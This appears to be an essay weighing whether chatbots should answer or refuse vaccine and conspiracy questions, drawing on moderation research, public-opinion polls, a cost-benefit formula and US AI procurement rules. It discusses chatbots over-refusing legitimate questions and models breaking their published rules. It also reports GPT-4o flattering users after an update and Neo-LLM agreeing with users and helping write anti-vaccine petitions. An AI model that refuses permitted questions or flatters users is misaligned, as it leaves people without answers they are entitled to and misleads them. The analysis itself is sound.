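Someone who gets a refusal can look elsewhere, and some of the alternatives are much worse. In December 2023 the conspiracy website Natural News promoted a planned health chatbot that would be free of censorship by "Big Tech, Big Government and Big Pharma", according to Respectful Insolence's *a quack is launching his own ai chatbot in 2024* (2023). That chatbot appears to be Neo-LLM. Tangermann's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Creating Special AIs to Agree With Their Bizarre Delusions* reports that its makers trained it on more than 100,000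 Natural News articles, and also describes a custom bot designed to convince parents not to vaccinate. Greece Fact Check reports that Neo-LLM agrees with its users and helps them write anti-vaccine petitions.

Nobody outside the project seems to know how many people have downloaded Neo-LLM, though its promotional videos have tens of thousands of views. Most people who get a refusal will probably just use a search engine.

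Searching online can also mislead people. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge popular news articles, some of which professional fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. In four experiments, encouraging people to search online made them 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to believe a false article. In one experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed in the other direction.

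A fifth experiment tracked the search results and found the effect mainly among people who got low-quality ones. There are often few good pages about new false stories, whereas a search for MMR and autism turns up decades of research and fact-checks, so the risk there is probably lower. A smaller study of 104 people, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite effect, with participants finding misleading videos less credible after searching for information about them.

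Experts are also sometimes wrong, or surer than the evidence allows, as Facebook's reversal on the origin of COVID-19 showed. Costello and colleagues let participants choose their own conspiracy theories, and a common choice was that the virus came from a laboratory. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the participants' claims as false and 2% as true. A chatbot that refused to discuss anything called a conspiracy theory would therefore mostly refuse to discuss falsehoods, but it would also refuse to discuss a few open questions and true claims. By refusing, it would also withhold evidence that readers could check.

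Finally, refusals give private companies power over public debate. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) make this point about social media, where a few unelected people at profit-driven companies write the rules. They add that people with the power to suppress falsehoods may be tempted to suppress their opponents. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) describes a February 2024 review of six leading AI systems, in which broad, vague rules often led the systems to restrict speech too much. By April 2025, some of the systems had become more open.

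AI companies may have more of this power than social media companies do, because many products can run on one model. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten models to write flyers and poems criticizing governments. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that allow such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it, although the Board sent its requests from Australia. Some models cited a policy against criticizing named leaders and then wrote a flyer criticizing President Trump.

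The Board could not tell whether the companies intended any of this, and it did not ask about science. But models might similarly learn one government's position on vaccines and repeat it to users in other countries, who would have no way of knowing.

Answering gives companies power as well. If a chatbot can move belief by 12 points in a few minutes, the company that decides its answers about vaccines has more influence over a parent than one whose chatbot refuses to answer. That is a reason to insist that chatbots show their evidence, and it also means that refusing less would not settle who should make these decisions.

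### How the public weighs speech against harm

Kozyreva and colleagues tested how Americans make this trade-off. In late 2021 they asked 2,564 US adults to judge 16 invented cases in which someone had posted misinformation on social media about vaccines, climate change, elections or the Holocaust. The researchers randomly varied features such as who had posted, how many followers they had, whether they had done it before, and what harm followed. Participants decided whether to remove the posts and whether to punish the account.

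Respondents chose to remove the posts in 58% of the climate cases, 66% of the vaccine cases, 69% of the election cases and 71% of the Holocaust cases. Democrats usually wanted the posts removed. Republicans split almost evenly on vaccines and elections, and most preferred to do nothing about climate change denial. When the researchers asked directly which mattered more, 64% of Republicans chose freedom of expression and 66% of Democrats chose stopping disinformation.

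Republicans were also more likely to believe some of the false claims, but this doesn't seem to fully explain why they left more posts up. The gap between the parties remained when the researchers compared only people with accurate beliefs, which suggests that Republicans and Democrats weigh the two values differently.

Both groups cared about consequences. People were 9 percentage points more likely to remove a post that led to severe harm than one that led to no harm, while the poster's politics made little difference. If people judge chatbots similarly, they would accept a refusal to give a risky dose more readily than a refusal to discuss what causes autism.

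Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online content* (2025) reports that 60% of US adults in early 2025 wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, even if this limited freedom of information, down from 65% in 2023. Support was 73% among Democrats and 47% among Republicans. The wording of the question matters, however. FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) reports a poll in which 47% prioritized protecting free speech in politics, even if some deceptive content got through. FIRE campaigns for free speech, and its question was about government regulation of AI in political messaging.

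This evidence is about removing posts, so it applies to chatbot refusals only by analogy. Removing a post silences the person who wrote it, while a refusal leaves the person who asked without an answer. Someone who would delete a post claiming that MMR causes autism might still want a chatbot to explain why the claim is wrong. Kozyreva and colleagues also told participants exactly what harm each post had caused, but nobody knows what harm an answer will cause before a chatbot replies.

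People may also support refusals in general but dislike the ones they get. When Zheng and colleagues asked participants how ethical each chatbot reply was, the type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in their ratings, while whether the user's motive was harmless or malicious explained less than 0.1%.

### Whether pleasing skeptics costs trust among everyone else

An AI company that relaxed its rules to win over skeptics could lose other users. Most Democrats in the Pew survey wanted more restriction than most Republicans did, so no single rule can satisfy both. Relaxing the rules would not please every Republican either, since nearly half of them wanted companies to restrict false information.

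Skeptics are also a minority, so a small loss of trust among everyone else could outweigh a large gain among them. In KFF's poll, about 7% of adults called all four vaccine myths true. If a change in a chatbot's answers raised trust by one point on a seven-point scale among this 7% and lowered it by 0.1 points among the other 93%, average trust would fall by 0.023 points. The gain would add 0.07 points to the average, and the loss would subtract 0.093. Both effects are assumptions, since nobody has measured either.

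People would probably notice if a chatbot started to lean toward one group. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) describes fact-checking chatbots that researchers designed to lean left or right. Liberals and conservatives generally felt politically further from the chatbot that leaned the other way. ChatGPT also became less persuasive to people when DiGiuseppe and Robison told them that it favored the other party. A chatbot with a reputation for indulging vaccine skeptics might therefore become less persuasive to people who trust the research, including on subjects where those people are mistaken.

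Whether there is a trade-off depends on what the chatbot does to please skeptics. Answering their questions politely and showing the evidence should do little harm. Falsely telling them that the evidence on MMR is evenly divided would be much riskier, and would give other users a good reason to trust the chatbot less.

### A rough calculation

We can compare answering with refusing by adding up what each does for a typical person who asks a question. Answering is better when

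eB + shH + dkV > mH

The left side adds up the losses from a refusal: the corrections it prevents (eB), the harm from worse sources (shH), and the value of later questions people no longer bring to the chatbot (dkV). The right side is the harm from answering (mH). Every value in this table is an assumption.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of users whose false belief the answer corrects | 5% |
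| s | Share who go to another source after a refusal | 60% |
| h | Share of those whom the other source misleads | 15% |
| d | Share who abandon the chatbot after a refusal | 5% |
| k | Later questions each of them would have asked it | 10 |
| B | Benefit of correcting one person | 1 |
| H | Harm of misleading one person | 1 |
| V | Value lost with each later question | 0.01 |
| m | Share whom the chatbot's answer misleads | Unknown |

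The left side is 0.05 + 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.145, so answering is better unless it misleads more than 14.5% of the people who ask.

A little evidence supports some of these guesses. The search experiments suggest that 15% is possible for h but probably too high for a subject as well covered as MMR. The chat logs that Kireyev studied are only a loose guide to d, because leaving one conversation is different from giving up on a chatbot. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which covered emotional and ethical subjects, found that users stopped interacting or escalated when a chatbot repeated the same refusal word for word, so d could be higher for people who ask several times.

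As for m, a researcher told Vaccines Today that 10–15% of chatbots' health answers in his tests were inaccurate. These were older models, and an inaccurate answer does not mislead everyone who reads it. If 15% of answers were inaccurate and a third of readers believed the mistake, m would be 5%, well below the threshold.

The next table shows how the threshold moves when one or two assumptions change and the others stay the same.

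| Changed assumption | Answering wins if m is below |
|---|---|
| None | 14.5% |
| Refusals cost no trust (d = 0) | 14% |
| Each lost question is worth ten times as much (V = 0.1) | 19% |
| The same, and each user would have asked 100 more (k = 100) | 64% |
| Misleading someone is ten times as harmful (H = 10) | 9.6% |
| Fewer people go elsewhere, and other sources are better (s = 20%, h = 5%) | 6.5% |

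Under the original assumptions, trust makes almost no difference. It contributes 0.005 of the 0.145, and removing it lowers the threshold by only half a point. Almost all of the case for answering comes from the people the answer corrects and the people a worse source would mislead.

Trust would matter as much as the worse sources only if k times V were 18 times larger, which could happen if the later questions were as important as this one. If someone who abandons the chatbot takes each of those questions to another source, and the chatbot would have misled 2% of such people, the loss from each question would be 0.05 + 0.15 - 0.02 = 0.18, and the threshold would rise to 23%. A parent about to decide on a series of vaccines might be in this position. Most people's later questions are probably about recipes and emails, so a much smaller V seems right for the average user.

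When a mistake would be very harmful, the threshold falls toward s times h, or 9% here. The choice then depends on whether the chatbot's answer would mislead fewer people than the sources they would turn to after a refusal. This could favor refusing a question about doses, because many parents would call a doctor or pharmacist.

The formula also somewhat overstates the case for answering, because it leaves out people who find a correction elsewhere. If other sources corrected 5% of the people who went to them, the threshold would drop from 14.5% to 11.5%. This is a realistic concern, since parents in the HPV trial who read a government page did at least as well as those who talked to a chatbot. But the formula also leaves out people who only see a screenshot of the refusal, and counting their lost trust would strengthen the case for answering.

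Answering a question about MMR and autism looks better than refusing under most plausible assumptions. Refusing would be better if the chatbot often got the answer wrong, or if nearly everyone who got a refusal went on to a good source.

### Answering a question and writing propaganda

Preventing harm matters more when someone asks for an article claiming that MMR causes autism, because the harm falls on other people. Kozyreva and colleagues make a similar distinction for social media between telling a friend an unfounded opinion and deliberately spreading a harmful falsehood to an unlimited audience. Readers of an article see only what its author chose to publish, whereas a parent who asks a chatbot a question can also ask a follow-up.

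If the article reached 1,000 readers and misled 2% of them, it would mislead 20 people. If half of the people who met a refusal got an equally persuasive article elsewhere, each refusal would spare 10 readers on average. Counting each misled reader as a harm of 1, refusals would prevent much more harm than they caused. Even if a refusal always made the requester abandon the chatbot, losing ten later questions worth 0.18 each would be a loss of only 1.8.

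The 2% is the least certain number. In three experiments reported in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022) found that seeing one piece of true or false information about COVID-19 vaccines did not significantly change people's willingness to get vaccinated. But Kozyreva and colleagues cite research in which exposure to misinformation reduced the intention to vaccinate by more than six percentage points. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that misinformation has large effects on beliefs and small ones on intentions. If the article misled only 0.2% of its readers, a refusal would spare one person, and the decision whether to refuse would be close.

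Refusals also prevent less harm when a substitute is easy to find. If 90% of requesters could get an equally good article from a tool like Neo-LLM, each refusal would spare two readers instead of ten. An article with a dozen readers would do little harm, but a chatbot usually can't tell how many people will read what it writes.

Someone who asks for propaganda is also more likely to spread a falsehood than someone a chatbot has misled in conversation. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after talking to one of the four newer models. The share who would publicly post in favor of the theory rose by less than 9 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, the models that raised belief the most, and neither increase was statistically significant. When the models argued against the theory, that share fell by 24 points. Most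 people seem cautious about sharing a claim they have just come to believe, but someone who asks for an article presumably already wants to publish it.

Some people, such as debate students or nurses preparing for difficult conversations, have good reasons to ask for such an article. Many requests fall somewhere in between. "What are the best arguments against the MMR vaccine?" is a question, but somebody could paste the answer into a leaflet. A chatbot can set out each argument with the evidence for and against it. This gives skeptics, students and nurses what they need, while a campaigner would have to remove the evidence against each argument before printing the answer.

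## Whether publishing the rules reduces suspicion

Some refusals are worth keeping, such as refusing to write vaccine propaganda or to explain how to grow a pathogen. A company could try to make these refusals easier to accept by publishing its rules. Nobody seems to have tested whether that works on people who distrust scientific institutions. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from research on social media users and removed posts. The most relevant chatbot experiments had general samples of Americans discuss politics.

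### What a skeptic could check

A company can be open in at least four ways, and each lets a skeptic check something different.

| Kind of openness | Example | What a skeptic could check | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason given with the refusal | "I can't suggest a dose because I can't examine your child." | Whether the reason makes sense, and whether it changes when they ask again | Whether the reason is the real cause |
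| A published rule | Google's guidelines for Gemini | Whether the refusal fits the text | Unpublished guidelines, and how the company trained the model |
| Published data or an outside audit | Refusal rates for matched requests for and against vaccine mandates | Whether the chatbot treats both sides alike | Why any difference exists |
| An appeal, or a say in the rules | A person reviews the refusal, or a public panel votes on the rule | How often appeals succeed, and whether the panel changed anything | How the company chose the reviewers or the panel |

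Most skeptics care whether the chatbot treats them like everyone else, which is very hard for one person to check. If a chatbot refused 2% of skeptical questions and 1% of other questions, a person would need to ask about 2,300 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An outside auditor can ask that many, but then the skeptic has to trust the auditor.

Published data can also mislead. Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* attributes any higher rate of moderation against conservatives to their sharing more material from untrustworthy sources. A chatbot could likewise refuse skeptics more often because more of them ask for anti-vaccine leaflets. Publishing only the refusal totals would then seem to confirm the bias skeptics suspected, so an audit should compare matched requests.

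Letting the public help write a chatbot's rules is the rarest kind of openness. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Skeptics would probably want to know how many of the participants shared their doubts.

### Why a fair process might help

Procedural justice is the theory that people will accept a decision they dislike if they think a fair process produced it. The psychologist Tom Tyler developed much of it by studying how people respond to courts and the police. A fair process usually means that the people affected have a say, the rules apply consistently to everyone, and someone can correct mistakes. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) cites research in which people who saw a moderation process as fair were more satisfied even when the decision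 went against them.

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Bush v. Gore, the ruling that settled the 2000 US presidential election. Officials complied quickly, and the Supreme Court's standing did not measurably fall. But the Court had built up goodwill over two centuries, while AI companies have had only a few years to do so, and many skeptics may feel none toward them.

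### Explanations for removed posts

The largest early test used Reddit, a site of volunteer-moderated discussion communities. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied a sample of 32 million posts. When moderators explained why they had removed a post, its author was less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from people had no significant advantage over explanations from bots.

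This shows that explanations can help people follow the rules, which is different from trusting whoever wrote them. Users may learn to obey a rule they still resent. Moderators who explain removals may also run friendlier communities, which could explain part of the result.

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) came closer to measuring attitudes in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, a survey of 907 Reddit users a few hours after a removal. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. People who had read the community's rules or received an explanation were more likely to call the removal fair and to say they would post again. However, people who were already cooperative may be more likely to read rules.

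Most Reddit communities don't tell people that moderators have removed their posts. Some people who found out on their own made up theories about how moderation worked, and these theories reinforced their negative attitudes. A chatbot that only partly complies with a request could prompt similar guesswork.

A newer and larger study, *Who, Why, and How* (2026), covers almost 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. Users complied more and censored themselves less after a bot moderated them than after a person did. Bots and people handled different problems, though, which may partly explain the result. Account issues made up about 55% of the bots' explanations and about 15% of those from moderators' personal accounts. A problem with an account is probably easier to fix, and less insulting, than a judgment that a post is harmful.

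*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) found that Reddit users who saw an explanation of why someone else's post was removed went on to post more. People who see a screenshot of a chatbot refusal may likewise be less inclined to suspect a cover-up if it includes a sensible reason.

In Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community*, Jhaver asks whether it is fair to expect volunteer moderators to do the extra work of explaining removals. A chatbot can write an explanation with almost no extra work for its makers, so they can't give that reason for leaving one out.

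### A link to the rules can backfire

Evidence from a randomized experiment is less favorable to publishing rules. In *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal an offensive post that a moderator had removed. Some people learned only that the post had broken the platform's rules. Others also got a working link to the rules, and a third group learned the specific reason, either profanity or hate speech. The researchers also varied whether the moderator was a person or an algorithm.

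The table compares each message with giving no further information when an algorithm had removed a profane post. Effects are on seven-point scales, and only those in bold were statistically significant.

| What people rated | Link to the rules | Specific reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | +0.04 | **+0.41** |
| Fairness of the process | -0.17 | +0.03 |
| Fairness of the outcome | **-0.28** | -0.05 |
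| Legitimacy | -0.16 | +0.01 |
| Trust in the moderator | **-0.26** | -0.08 |

The link made people trust the algorithm less and did not make it seem more transparent. It also made the outcome seem less fair, but not when a human moderator sent it. Perhaps a link from a machine feels dismissive. Giving a specific reason seemed more transparent but did not increase trust.

These effects are small, and participants judged the removal of someone else's offensive post. A parent with an honest question about the MMR vaccine would have more at stake. Still, the experiment suggests that a chatbot should state the relevant rule and explain how it applies instead of linking to a long document.

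Pan and colleagues compared decision-makers instead of explanations. They showed 93 US Facebook users contested posts from a pool covering subjects such as vaccination and electoral fraud. The researchers randomly varied whether Facebook had supposedly removed each post and whether the decision came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants then rated the decision-maker's legitimacy on a scale with a 20-point range.

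Expert panels scored about 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. But whoever made the decision, people who strongly agreed with it gave scores about 7.4 points higher than those who strongly disagreed. Replacing an algorithm with an expert panel could therefore offset only about a quarter of that difference.

The low score for juries suggests that companies may not win over skeptics through public participation. About 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views. It is also unclear whether skeptics would share the preference for experts. The panels in this experiment supposedly included specialists in fields such as law and journalism, but a panel of vaccine researchers might reassure most people and still confirm a skeptic's suspicions.

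### Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

A company could also disclose a chatbot's aim before the conversation starts. Orchinik and Rand tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, published in September 2026 as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Participants discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The researchers had told both models to change participants' minds.

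Some participants first read a general warning that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present evidence selectively. In the Grok experiment, another group read the same warning and also learned which side the model would argue for. A control group read neither.

Across both experiments, the warnings cut the models' persuasive effect by 48%. In the Grok experiment, the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the version that disclosed the model's side reduced it by 3.5. The difference was far from statistically significant, though a real difference of a few points could have gone undetected.

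Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. Disclosure made people more careful but didn't noticeably change their trust in AI in general. The researchers did not test whether people trusted a chatbot more because it had disclosed its aim.

A warning would not necessarily halve the effect of accurate answers about MMR. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently when a conversation concerns facts. When Costello and colleagues warned conspiracy believers that an AI would try to change their minds, the AI remained nearly as persuasive. People may discount an argument about housing policy once they know it is one-sided but still find it hard to dismiss specific evidence.

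### How openness can fail

Published rules can't reassure people who never read them. In 2018, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch reported that 74% of 543 students joining a fictitious social network skipped its privacy policy. A parent whose question a chatbot has just refused to answer might be more motivated to read the rules, but behavior specifications are long and partly written for developers. Most skeptics will probably hear about them from journalists or critics, who tend to quote the sentence that looks most suspicious.

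Reading the rules can also confirm a suspicion, for example that Gemini has to stay within the medical consensus or that Claude weighs harm to Anthropic. Publishing these rules may turn suspicion of hidden motives into open disagreement about what the rules should be. That is some progress, because people can argue about a rule they have read, but they may not trust the company any more.

Finally, models don't always follow their companies' published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned those rules into 2,360 test prompts and had AI models judge whether the replies complied. When judged by their own company's models, Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

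These figures overstate how often people would see a violation, because the researchers chose prompts that drew out both good and bad replies. The models are also old. The Google figure is weak evidence about Gemini's current guidelines because it is based on 2022 rules for a research chatbot called Sparrow. The AI judges made mistakes too. They marked down models that explained how to perform CPR, because a literal reading of OpenAI's rule called for generic advice and a disclaimer.

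Even a model that follows its published rules perfectly might not satisfy a skeptic, because it could still give a parent almost no explanation. Under the version of OpenAI's rules used in the audit, most refusals should be a single sentence with a brief apology and no preaching. GPT-4.1 did well on this rule, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to write too much.

When a chatbot departs from its published rules, skeptics may see evidence of a second, secret set. But outsiders can identify a departure only if they know the rules. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o flatter users, and critics could point out that this contradicted OpenAI's published specification. Publishing rules therefore makes it easier to catch a company breaking them, which should make the company more trustworthy even if each failure loses it some trust.

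### When a government demands neutrality

The US government has made some openness a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register), sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that models must be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that they must not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

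Companies can meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications or test results. They don't have to reveal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, explains how to apply the order. Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts, bias tests and the types of output that filters block.

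That last list is close to what a skeptic would want to see, but it is optional, and the information goes to the agency. Neither the order nor the guidance requires companies to publish it. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies have since applied the principles in different ways. The Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff about them in a May letter. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, rewrote its contract clause several times:

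- In March 2026, the first draft named DEI as a dogma that AI systems may not favor, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026).
- The revised draft kept the ban on favoring "ideological dogmas" but no longer mentioned DEI, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.
- In August, technology companies still objected to the "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported.
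- The version that took effect on October 19 mostly drops that term and the ban on partisan judgments. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity.

The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend a model at any time. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that an October 20 memo supplies contract language for both principles and calls compliance mandatory.

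Whether this makes a chatbot's neutrality more credible probably depends on who is judging. A Republican who thinks ChatGPT leans left might be reassured that a Republican administration had tested it, while a Democrat might trust it less for the same reason. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) warns that the order may suppress references to systemic racism. People who distrust every government may see political pressure as another reason to doubt the chatbot.

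These are inferences, but they fit DiGiuseppe and Robison's results on party bias. Republicans and Democrats could also swap places if a Democratic administration took over the tests.

Neither the order nor the budget office's guidance mentions vaccines or climate change. But an official could cite the rule about uncertainty to demand more hedging on vaccines and autism, since the CDC now describes the evidence as incomplete. For MMR, that would push chatbots toward false balance in the name of truth-seeking. A published test with matched questions and scoring criteria would be more credible than an agency's assurance, because people on both sides could run the test themselves.

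### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies separated people by their trust in scientists or health agencies. The closest evidence is that people judged moderation as less fair or legitimate when they disagreed with it. Skeptics would often disagree with a chatbot's refusal about vaccines, so publishing the rules may reduce their suspicion less than other people's. But the moderation studies can't show this, because disagreeing with one decision is different from distrusting the institution behind it.

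A better experiment would recruit equal numbers of skeptics and non-skeptics, based on a survey about scientists and health agencies a week earlier. It would vary two things at random:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's reply to one question about vaccines or climate change | Direct answer with evidence, bare refusal, explained refusal, or partial compliance |
| What people read beforehand | Nothing about the rules, or a short rule stating that the chatbot may decline some questions but will always admit it |

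Each person would also ask several ordinary questions, so that the refusal did not dominate the conversation. Partial compliance would break the published rule, which would show whether breaking a rule damages trust more than having no rule.

Right afterward, participants would say why they thought the chatbot had replied as it did and whether the company had the right to set its rules. Four weeks later, they would rate their trust in the chatbot and choose between it and a search engine for a new health question. The researchers should also measure beliefs about the topic.

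Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between how skeptics and non-skeptics react to two of the replies would take about 780 people for each combination of group and reply. With eight combinations, the study would need about 6,300 people at the four-week follow-up, which means recruiting about 7,800 if a fifth drop out. Testing whether the rule changes skeptics' reaction to one particular kind of refusal would require an even larger sample.

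The researchers would also withhold accurate health information for a month. They could limit the vaccine question to adults who are not about to make a decision about a child's shots, and give everyone a full answer at the end. These adults would have less at stake than worried parents, so the experiment might underestimate the strongest reactions.

If skeptics who had read the rule trusted the chatbot more four weeks after an explained refusal, companies would have a good reason to show users short rules. If the direct answer led to more trust whether or not skeptics had read the rule, publishing the rule would be a poor substitute for answering. If the groups differed on the first day but not after four weeks, a single refusal would probably affect lasting trust much less than people's immediate annoyance suggests.
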